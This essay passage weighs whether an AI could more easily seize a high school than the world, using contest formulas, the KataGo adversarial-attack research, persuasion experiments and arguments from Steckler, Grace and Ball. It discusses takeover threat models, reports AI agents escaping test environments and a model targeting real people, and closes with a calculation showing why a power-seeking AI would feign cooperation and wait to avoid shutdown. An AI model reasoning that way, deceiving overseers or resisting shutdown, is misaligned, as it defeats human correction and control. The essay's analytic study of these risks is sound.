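An AI that had read every staff email would still have to overcome whoever tried to stop it. A school can do very little to stop anyone by itself, because it has only locks, a front office and staff trained to teach. But a principal who found an AI changing her timetable could call the police, the district and a lawyer, and parents would soon call for help too. Nearly all of a school's protection is outside backing, meaning the help it can get from police, courts, government and the public.

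Humanity has no outside help if its armies and engineers lose. But they are a far bigger obstacle than a school's office staff, and they include everyone who might have come to the school's aid.

### What backing is worth

Economists who study lobbying and war often use a simple formula, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

chance of winning = own effort / (own effort + opponents' effort).

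In Rasch's formula each task has a fixed difficulty. Here the difficulty depends on who turns up to resist.

Suppose an AI can put in 100 units of effort, a school can put in 1, and the whole world, including the school, can put in 1,000. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Target | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| The school alone | 100 / 101 = 99% |
| The world | 100 / 1,100 = 9% |
| The school, if the world backs it fully | 100 / 1,100 = 9% |
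| The school, if full backing comes half the time | (99% + 9%) / 2 = 54% |

The sceptic is right that a school hardly ever has to defend itself alone, though people who think one would obviously be easy to take over usually imagine it that way. Full backing from outside cuts the AI's chance of success from near certainty to about one in eleven. Backing can make a school as hard to take over as the world, but no harder, because everyone who could help the school is already among the world's defenders. This assumes that the AI faces the same defenders making the same effort in both cases.

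The defenders of a school and the defenders of the world might not make the same effort. Police forces have procedures for trouble at a school, whereas nobody has practised defending the planet, and governments might argue for months about whether anything was wrong. If only 200 of the world's 1,000 units joined the fight, the AI's chance of taking over the world would rise to 33%, and a fully backed school would be harder to take over.

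But it is hard to imagine a government giving one high school its full backing, since that would leave its borders unguarded. If the local police sent 9 units, the AI would still have a 91% chance of winning. Governments would presumably send more once they realised what they were facing, but they might realise it late or not at all. If the AI steered the school in secret, it might never face the police. With the numbers in the table, the AI would be more likely to lose than win only if the school got full backing at least 55% of the time.

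### Keeping a school after seizing it

The formula describes a single contest with a winner and a loser, but an AI that seized a school would have to keep winning. A school takeover, by definition, leaves the rest of the world running, so the ousted principal, the parents and the police would still be there and could keep trying to take the school back. Humanity could not reverse a completed world takeover.

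If an AI that has seized a school has a 90% chance of surviving each year's attempts to remove it, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Having to keep the school can make that task harder than taking over the world, which backing alone could not do. For example, a stronger AI that can put in 1,000 units has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If the school gets full backing half the time, the AI has a 75% chance of seizing it, but only a 26% chance of seizing it and keeping it for ten years.

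The result depends on how long the AI has to keep control of the school. At the same yearly rate, it would have a 99.8% chance of lasting a week. Most parents would say that an AI had taken over their school if it ran the school for a term, even though control over the world has to be permanent to count as a takeover.

It also depends on the world takeover being quick. An AI that took ten years would face opponents the whole time. If it too had a 90% chance of surviving each year, its chance of taking over the world would fall from 50% to 17%, and the school would be the easier target again. Even a quick victory might not last, because the people who could resist an AI include those who keep its power stations running. Killing them all would end the resistance, but the AI would then need to do their jobs.

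An AI that could beat the world's defenders in an open contest could presumably beat them each time they tried to retake the school, and after a few defeats they might stop trying. Holding the school is a serious problem mainly for an AI that could take over the world with one sudden move that left nobody able to resist, but had no comparable move to use on a school.

Such an AI might also be unable to use most of its strength against a school, because taking one over means leaving the teachers and pupils alive and able to work. If only a tenth of the weaker AI's 100 units were usable, its chance against a fully backed school would be 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, compared with 9% against the world. The school would then be harder to take over than the world, even with the same defenders making the same effort.

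This comparison is fair as long as the AI may use any means against either target and its only limit at the school is that most of those means would destroy the school.

Similarly, armed forces can destroy a great deal and still not get what they want from the people they bomb. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI.

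### The Go program that lost to a weak player

In all these sums, an AI's 100 units are worth the same against every opponent. The best evidence that this assumption can be badly wrong comes from Go, a board game in which two players use stones to surround territory. A free program called KataGo plays it far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

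KataGo gets stronger the more positions it examines before each move. When it examined about 4,000, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97% of the games. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. In a typical defeat, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

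The adversary was bad at Go. Human amateurs could beat it, although it could beat a program that beats the world's best professionals. So these players can't all fit on one scale:

- KataGo beats the professionals.
- The adversary beats KataGo.
- Amateurs beat the adversary.

The adversary could beat KataGo but not an amateur, with the same software, under the same rules and on the same day. Beating KataGo is harder by any ordinary standard, so this result meets the conditions for a true counterexample to the third premise, though only in a board game.

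People could use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same weakness to beat several other leading Go programs.

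### Attempts to repair it

To correct KataGo's misjudgments, its developers changed its training in December 2022 so that a small fraction of its practice games started from positions it misjudged. By May 2023, a new version beat the original adversary in all 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

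In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own remedy, which the developers had continued for another year. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

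| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on the misjudged positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

In all of these games the defending program examined about 65,000 positions per move. The defences made the program harder to beat, and so did examining more positions. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions. But Tseng and colleagues found that each defence protected well only against attacks the program had already faced. Slightly different rings, which a human would have handled as easily as the old ones, fooled it again. They also found an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A human expert managed to copy several of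 the new attacks.

In August 2026 KataGo began using transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the new networks have the old weakness. The switch to transformers probably didn't remove it, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had it too, but the new networks are much stronger than theirs and may differ in other ways that affect the weakness.

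A match in July 2026 shows how good KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, most people in the game had thought he would do well to win once. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed the handicap because humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Yet Pelrine, who knew the blind spot, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

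So an AI could be far better than us at getting what it wants and still lose to a fifteen-year-old who happened to find the right weakness. In the contest formula, the AI's 100 units might count as only 1 against her, so the school would have an even chance without help from the police.

But a weakness like that might save the world as well as the school, and far more people would be looking for it. The school has an advantage only because its defenders have more time to look. If an AI ran a high school for years, a thousand bored teenagers could spend every school day finding out what confused it, and they would tell each other. An AI that took over the world quickly would give its opponents much less time.

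I wouldn't rely on teenagers to find a capable AI's weaknesses. People played the Go program KataGo for about three years without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting its blind spot, and finding it took a research team with a lot of computing power. KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats, because the team's adversarial program practised against a fixed copy. A capable AI would notice that it kept losing and change its approach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Reporters needed only days to break an AI vending machine, but that AI wasn't superhuman at much that running a shop involves.

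### How hard is it to seize an army?

The 1,000 units in the example mostly represent armed forces, and people disagree greatly about how much of an obstacle those would be. Perry World House's sceptical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that advanced AI will give its owner a crushing military lead and could even bring down the American government. Karnofsky goes further in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, arguing that AIs could literally defeat the whole world's combined forces and then kill, enslave or confine everyone.

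Jake Steckler, who commanded a company in the U.S. Army, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that seizing military power is much harder than such writers suggest. He takes recent incidents seriously, including AI agents escaping from their test environments and hacking companies, but he doubts that they lead to AI overthrowing governments by force. He says that to do so, AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, persuade or frighten armed forces into standing down, or combine these.

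The first obstacle Steckler describes is that the military is unlikely to hand enough control to AI. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its military equipment, which is generally locked up and not connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and the power grid. Even today's drones with onboard AI need people to launch them.

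The military would become vulnerable only if the country replaced much of this equipment with technology that doesn't exist yet, and armed forces change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects people to grow more alert to the dangers of AI in the meantime.

Steckler mainly responds to Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. He quotes a passage in which she describes AI agents doing more and more of an AI company's work until they control the company and the development of its future systems. She argues that by then governments and militaries may depend fully on AI, and the agents might be able to seize hard power. Steckler also links to similar accounts by Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman.

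None of them seems to have answered Steckler's essay directly, but Cotra's argument contains part of a reply. She describes a future in which armed forces have come to rely on AI. Helicopters that no AI can control today don't count against that, so the disagreement is about how fast the military will change and how much it will hand over to AI. The military's floppy disks are good evidence that it changes slowly when nothing forces it to.

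War may force militaries to take people out of their decisions, even if they don't want to. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that competition pushes militaries this way because fighting may become too fast and complex for humans to keep up. If one side's drones wait for a person to approve each shot and the other's don't, the first side may have to stop requiring approval. This is a reason to think that Steckler's obstacle could shrink quickly, but not evidence that it already has.

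### Many obstacles at once

Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks takeover is improbable because the AI would have to overcome all of them. If there were four, and an AI had a 50% chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

That calculation treats the obstacles as independent, and they probably aren't. An AI clever enough to build its own weapons factories unnoticed would probably also be better than most at persuading generals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI can overcome all four obstacles and a 50% chance that it can't overcome any. Its chance of overcoming each one is still 50%, but so is its chance of overcoming all four. Having more than one route also helps the AI. With three independent routes, each with a 6% chance of success, it would have about a 17% chance of succeeding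 by at least one.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says that classic arguments about AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that AIs would be powerful enough to take over very easily, by many different paths. If takeover is hard, an AI that wants power has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. Steckler in effect denies that takeover would be easy, at least where armies are concerned.

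Steckler has much less to say against an AI that doesn't need to beat an army, such as one that uses a virus to kill everyone. Soldiers can catch a virus like anyone else, and helicopters can't stop it. Karnofsky counts killing everyone as a defeat for humanity, so Steckler could be right about seizing military power without refuting Karnofsky.

If Steckler is right, the world is harder to take over than the example assumed, but the school is hardly any harder. If the world can commit 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the original AI's chance of taking over the world falls from 9% to 1%, while its chance of seizing a school that gets full backing half the time falls only from 54% to 50%. His argument therefore supports the premise that taking over a school is easier than taking over the world. It also makes it less likely that any AI could take over the world, based on the strength of armies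 rather than on how well the AI could deal with school staff.

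## Whether people would hand over control

An AI could take control without force if people gave it what it wanted. They might appoint it to run something, or get into the habit of doing what it suggests. Either way it would need standing, meaning the legal rights, offices, money and trust that let an agent act through other people. A principal has plenty of standing inside her school, so a teacher who gets a note from her about an assembly usually does what it says without asking why. The teacher would ignore the same note from a stranger, however well written it was.

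To take over the school, the AI would have to win over the staff against the school board's wishes, deceive the board, or refuse to leave when the board wanted it gone. If the board freely chose to put the AI in charge, that wouldn't be a takeover.

### What cleverness buys

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the usual argument for AI takeover assumes an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh every other advantage ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should outweigh all of them.

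Most of Grace's evidence is about people. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than that of about 98% of the population, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be cleverer than the public on average, but not by much. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also notices that many people who get rich or famous through cleverness do so by displaying it, as novelists and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use their cleverness to make decisions, get rich or famous less often.

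She thinks people owe most of their power to the society around them. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from overseas. How much of society's power Bob can use depends on whether he has a job and citizenship, and whether anyone listens to him. An AI might have none of these advantages. It may have no vote and no property, and its owners would probably keep whatever it earned. Employers also can't be sure what an AI's goals are, which gives them a reason to prefer a person who does the job equally well.

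The evidence about politicians is weaker than it looks. Suppose more intelligence always helps a candidate, but money and charm help too. Few people have a great deal of all three, so most winners will be fairly clever people with money and charm. Their average intelligence would be unremarkable even though extra intelligence always helped.

A more common objection is that people are all about equally intelligent compared with what is possible. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny next to the gap between either of them and a superintelligence. If so, comparing the salaries of more and less intelligent people is a poor way to estimate what a superintelligence could do.

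Grace answers with chess, where players have Elo ratings. The gap *d* between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player 400 points ahead can expect a score of about 0.91, and one 2,000 points ahead about 0.99999. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. She puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from an online forum. So the human range may be anywhere from somewhat narrower than the range below amateurs to five times as wide. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur play in the 1950s to world-champion level in 1997.

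Her answer shows that people differ widely in chess ability. But she compares the range of human ability with the range below it, and Bostrom's point is about the range above it. We also can't infer from chess how much a superhuman mind would gain in a school, because people, unlike chess pieces, can refuse to cooperate.

Grace's strongest comparison may be with corporations. They have the money, staff and legal rights that her AI lacks, they can do things no individual could, and their goals don't match ours very well. Yet we don't generally expect them to end humanity. She concludes that the standard argument for AI risk would apply to corporations too, unless it explains why AI is different. One difference may be that a corporation must act through employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. An AI that staffed its company with copies of itself might avoid that problem, but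 it would still face it in a school full of human teachers.

### Stephen Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar point in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, there is nothing he can do. Cegłowski expects the objection that Hawking couldn't move, and replies that an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped him hold on to it.

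The comparison with Hawking and a cat is unfair to the AI in one important way, because Hawking couldn't explain anything to the cat. An AI shares a language with the chemistry teacher, so it can offer her money, lie to her, threaten her or give her a good argument. She can call a lawyer, though, which a cat can't do. People also manage to get cats into carriers, often by leaving the carrier open for a few days with food inside.

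Cegłowski's example still resembles a school in one way, because a particular cat has to go into the carrier. Anyone who just needed a cat in a carrier could pick the friendliest one at an animal shelter.

### What a short conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far AIs can shift people's political views by talking to them. They tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they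 initially disagreed.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Instructing them to provide information made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Giving them personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would need to know a school's staff well before it could win them over. But the details were things like age, party and starting opinion, which are very different from knowing whom the chemistry teacher trusts.

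Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with money at stake. They recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers. Some quiz takers chatted with a person who earned more for steering them to a particular answer, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' suggested answer 59.9% of the time. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. DeepSeek v3, another AI model, was clearly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

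AIs can also beat experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people on ten political issues, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Points the humans moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
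| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when it was made to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it averaged 294 words a message, against their 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

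So the AI's advantage seems to come largely from writing a lot of text quickly. That would help it when emailing a school governor. It might help much less in a staff meeting, where 294 words take about two minutes to say and other people want to speak. Nobody has run the same contest face to face.

### From opinions to actions

Someone who has moved ten points on a scale hasn't agreed to do anything, but AIs can also get people to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

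In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

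An AI trying to run a school against the board's wishes could therefore probably get a teacher who already disliked the board to sign a letter against it. It might have difficulty getting her to do much more. In one of the petition studies, participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise extra money for the cause. Talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

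### A staff room for a year

To run a school, the AI would need people to do much more than click. Teachers would have to turn up and follow its timetable for months, while the board told them to stop and threatened to fire them. In the experiments, the AI spent a few minutes alone with each participant, and the researchers paid them to be there. In a school, the principal would be there to argue against the AI, and teachers would compare what it had told each of them.

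The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

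An AI could keep talking, of course. Suppose it has a chat with a teacher every month that moves her by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next chat. Just after each chat, the total effect approaches

10 + (10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.4²) + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points,

and it drops to about 7 before the next one. This might win over a teacher who was undecided, but not one who started at 5 out of 100.

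An AI could chat with people more often than once a month. But the same calculation for daily chats gives an effect of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so later chats must have less effect than the first. Nobody seems to have measured how much the effect shrinks over a year.

The quiz offers a hint, because Liu and colleagues found that people became harder to mislead as it went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, to about 4 points by the tenth. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance changed little among people who had the same experience with a human persuader.

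An AI in a school would have far more than ten chances to lose people's trust. If it falsely told the staff that the board had approved a new timetable, they could find out with one phone call. The AI would do better to be honest most of the time, as human swindlers often are, and lie only when it mattered. Pupils would also try to talk the AI into things, much as reporters persuaded the AI running a newsroom vending machine to give away its stock.

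A superintelligence might be much more persuasive than any model in these experiments. The 2025 results are slight evidence that size alone wouldn't make it so, since the researchers predicted that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing would gain only about 3 points. Better training methods made a bigger difference, and nobody knows where the limit is. But the AI that beat the debaters won by supplying arguments faster than they could, and more arguments may not persuade a teacher who is afraid of losing her pension.

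### AIs on the ballot

Two men have already asked voters to give power to an AI. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, promising to govern through a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). Miller called himself its "meat avatar". According to StateScoop, VIC would have decided policy while Miller signed the paperwork and made public appearances.

The county would not put VIC on the ballot, so Miller's own name appeared instead. Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) explained that only qualified electors can be candidates in Wyoming, and that "VIC is not a registered voter". OpenAI, whose technology VIC used, shut down Miller's account, as Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reported. Miller came fourth in the August primary with 327 votes (3.0%), according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in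 Cheyenne, Wyoming (2024)*.

In Britain's July 2024 general election, businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve. NDTV's *UK Says No To AI. Virtual Candidate Finishes Last In Polls* (2024) reports that he was frustrated with standard politics and that the election watchdog had to issue a clarification about the candidacy. He finished last of eight candidates, with 179 of 52,363 votes (0.3%), according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

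These results are poor evidence that voters don't want to be governed by AI. Candidates without much backing usually do badly. Miller beat at least one candidate who had no chatbot, and AI Steve finished only five votes behind the Social Democratic Party. In each case, a person with ideas about how to govern built a campaign around a chatbot, so neither AI was seeking power itself.

Miller's campaign shows how an AI that can't hold an office could still decide what the office does, as long as the person who holds it keeps agreeing. Wyoming law kept VIC off the ballot, but if Miller had won, he could have signed whatever VIC produced. A school principal who did everything a chatbot told her would give it the same power without an election.

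In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement without asking voters. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human kept the legal responsibility. Diella still got further than VIC or AI Steve because one powerful person wanted it in government.

### Schools that say no

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

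These bans cover what pupils may use, not who runs the school, and New York's doesn't apply to high schools. But they show that a district can refuse AI in many schools with one decision. An AI that wanted a Los Angeles high school to welcome it would have to deal with people who had recently decided that students shouldn't use AI.

But a ban works best when people know they are dealing with an AI. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A school board that would never appoint a chatbot might still take advice from a consultant who got all his ideas from one.

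### Finding allies

Few people can hand over control of a school, and an AI can't choose who they are. If the school board has seven members, the AI needs four of them to agree. An AI trying to take over the world can look anywhere for people willing to help.

If one person in 10,000 would help, the AI has about a 1% chance of finding anyone in a school with 100 staff. Among eight billion people, it could expect 800,000 helpers. They wouldn't all need to know what they were doing, since many people will accept a package or rent out a server without asking much about the customer. Others might help out of sympathy. Grace imagines AIs that have no property or votes but speak so persuasively that people are always at risk of handing them power, because the AIs claim to be a suffering, oppressed minority.

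But eight hundred thousand helpers scattered across the planet couldn't make governments obey an AI, and most of them would hold no political office or military command. Whether the world is easier to win over than a school depends on what the AI needs people for. An AI that planned to release a virus might need only a handful of helpers with access to the right laboratory. If it wanted governments to hand over their powers one by one, it would need the consent of thousands of officials, many of whom would be harder to win over than a school board.

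Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire falls somewhere in between. He set out in 1532 with 168 men, horses and steel weapons. Local peoples who resented Inca rule helped him, and the empire had just been through a civil war. He didn't need everybody's support, and he could seek it from many groups with quarrels of their own. A school has far fewer quarrels, and the people on both sides of them usually still want a human in charge.

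Letting the AI choose its school would improve its chances of being given control. If one school board in 1,000 would put an AI in charge, and the AI approached 5,000 of them, it would have more than a 99% chance of finding a willing one. But because the board had agreed, this wouldn't be a takeover unless the board later changed its mind and the AI refused to leave. Teachers who had obeyed the AI because the board told them to would then lose that reason, and the AI would have to rely on whatever trust it had built up. It also wouldn't be a takeover if parents liked the AI enough to vote out the board and elect one that wanted to keep it.

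World takeover has no such exception. If people everywhere freely gave AI control that humanity could no longer reverse, or drifted into doing so through gradual disempowerment, that would count as a takeover even if nobody objected. So an AI that only accepted control people offered it could take over the world without being able to take over a school. This is partly a quirk of the definitions, but it also reflects a real difference. A school board that regrets its decision can turn to courts and police that still answer to people, but humanity could not if it had given AI control of the courts and police too.

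## What the absence of small takeovers shows

Nobody seems to have reported an AI taking over a school, whether by force, fraud or persuasion. People who find this reassuring could be relying on any of three claims:

- No AI has taken over a school.
- No AI could take one over today.
- No AI will ever be able to.

The evidence that no AI has taken over a high school is fairly good, because a school whose staff openly obeyed an AI against the board's wishes would soon be in the news, although one whose decisions an AI steered in secret might not be. But to conclude that no AI could do it today, we have to assume that an AI with the ability would have tried, and that somebody would have noticed. To conclude that no AI ever could, we also need a reason to think future systems will share the limits of current ones.

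### How long a failure stays reassuring

The backward argument compares what one AI could do to a school with what the same AI could do to the world on the same day. Someone who says that AI can't even run a school, so it will never take over the world, is instead drawing a conclusion about future systems from the limits of current ones.

An AI's failure to take over a school today can still show that an AI takeover of the world is some time away. On the earlier made-up scale, a school has a difficulty of −1 and the world a difficulty of 2. If "could" means having a better than even chance, an AI that couldn't take over the school has an ability of −1 at most, which is at least 3 short of what it would need to take over the world. If the best AI's ability rises by 1 a year, closing that gap will take at least three years. If ability rises by 6 a year, the gap could close in six months, and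 if a new training method adds 4 overnight, it could close overnight. The failure also guarantees no delay if a school is harder to take over than the world, because the AI might already be able to take over the world.

People do apply reassuring judgements about older systems to newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, used to give models access to the open internet during its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In July, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, used the access to target real people.

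### Rivers on a dry planet

The claim that no AI will ever be dangerous on this scale requires an argument about AI in general. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, makes such an argument about taking over the world, though not about schools, in his 2026 essay *2023*. Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. But he contends that even a misaligned superintelligence facing no AI-specific safeguards would fail to take over the world.

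Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and he distinguishes it from knowledge. Aristotle was surely cleverer than Ball, but Ball would do better on a biology exam. Ball doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have grown up to invent all of modern science, because nobody can work most of it out from first principles.

Some things can't be predicted any faster than they happen, however intelligent the predictor. Ball imagines a dry planet with mountains that is about to get rain. He thinks no superintelligence could predict from a map exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball thinks it often arises in economies, ecosystems and living cells. To find out what will happen, people have to run experiments, which take time and money.

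Other knowledge exists but is out of reach. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Ball's example, some knowledge is secret by law and some is spread across so many employees that no single person has it. An AI trying to take over the world would need money and hidden knowledge, would have to deal with systems it couldn't predict, and would keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. Ball doesn't think any one of these obstacles would stop it, but together they make him confident that AI is highly unlikely to wipe out or enslave humanity.

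One critic replied online that Ball overestimates how capable an AI would have to be. It would only need to be better than we are, not all-knowing or all-powerful. Ball rejects a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple. The critic thinks Ball may well be right, but that nobody needs relativity to make a bioweapon. He also compares today's AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless now but won't be in a year. He argues that once AI runs the armed forces, the laboratories and most of the economy, it will already have much of what Ball says it would struggle to get.

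Another reader objected that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. The objection goes too far, because some humans already have the money, laboratories and offices that Ball expects an AI to lack. But it suggests that the obstacles he describes depend on what people decide to give AI, and could shrink without AI becoming any smarter.

The river example also proves less than it seems to, because an overall outcome can be easier to predict than the details that produce it. We can predict that water will collect in the deepest basin without knowing exactly where the rivers will run, just as an election can be easier to predict than a single vote. An AI whose plan depended only on the overall outcome could ignore those details.

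Ball says he would support banning AI development if he believed that an AI could master molecular nanoengineering (building machines out of molecules) almost instantly, starting from what people know now. So he and his opponents disagree partly about how much an AI could do without slow experiments, and nobody can settle that by watching schools. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect an AI to take over a school, because that requires far less money and far fewer steps than taking over the world.

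### Why an able AI might wait

An AI that could take over a school might have good reasons to leave it alone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. In his story, researchers test an AI in a sealed environment, see its behaviour improve with every upgrade, and release it because the results are so good.

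*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that an AI has a motive to seem friendly because people are then less likely to shut it down or change its goals before it can resist.

Seizing a school would give the game away for very little. Suppose an AI values control in proportion to the number of people it controls. A school of 1,100 people is worth about one seven-millionth of the world. Suppose too that if the AI seizes the school, there is a 50% chance that people shut it down and it ends up with nothing. Let *s* be the value of the school and *p* the AI's chance of taking over the world later if it isn't caught, with the whole world worth 1. Then

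value of waiting = *p*

value of seizing the school = 0.5 × (*p* + *s*).

Seizing the school is the better choice only if *p* is smaller than *s*, meaning the AI's chance of later taking over the world is less than about one in seven million. An AI with a serious chance of taking over the world would leave the school alone, so we couldn't infer from its inaction whether it could have seized the school.

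This assumes that the AI wants as much control as possible and has time to wait. An AI that wanted something in one particular school would weigh the risks and benefits differently. So would an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month, unless it thought the replacement would share its goals.

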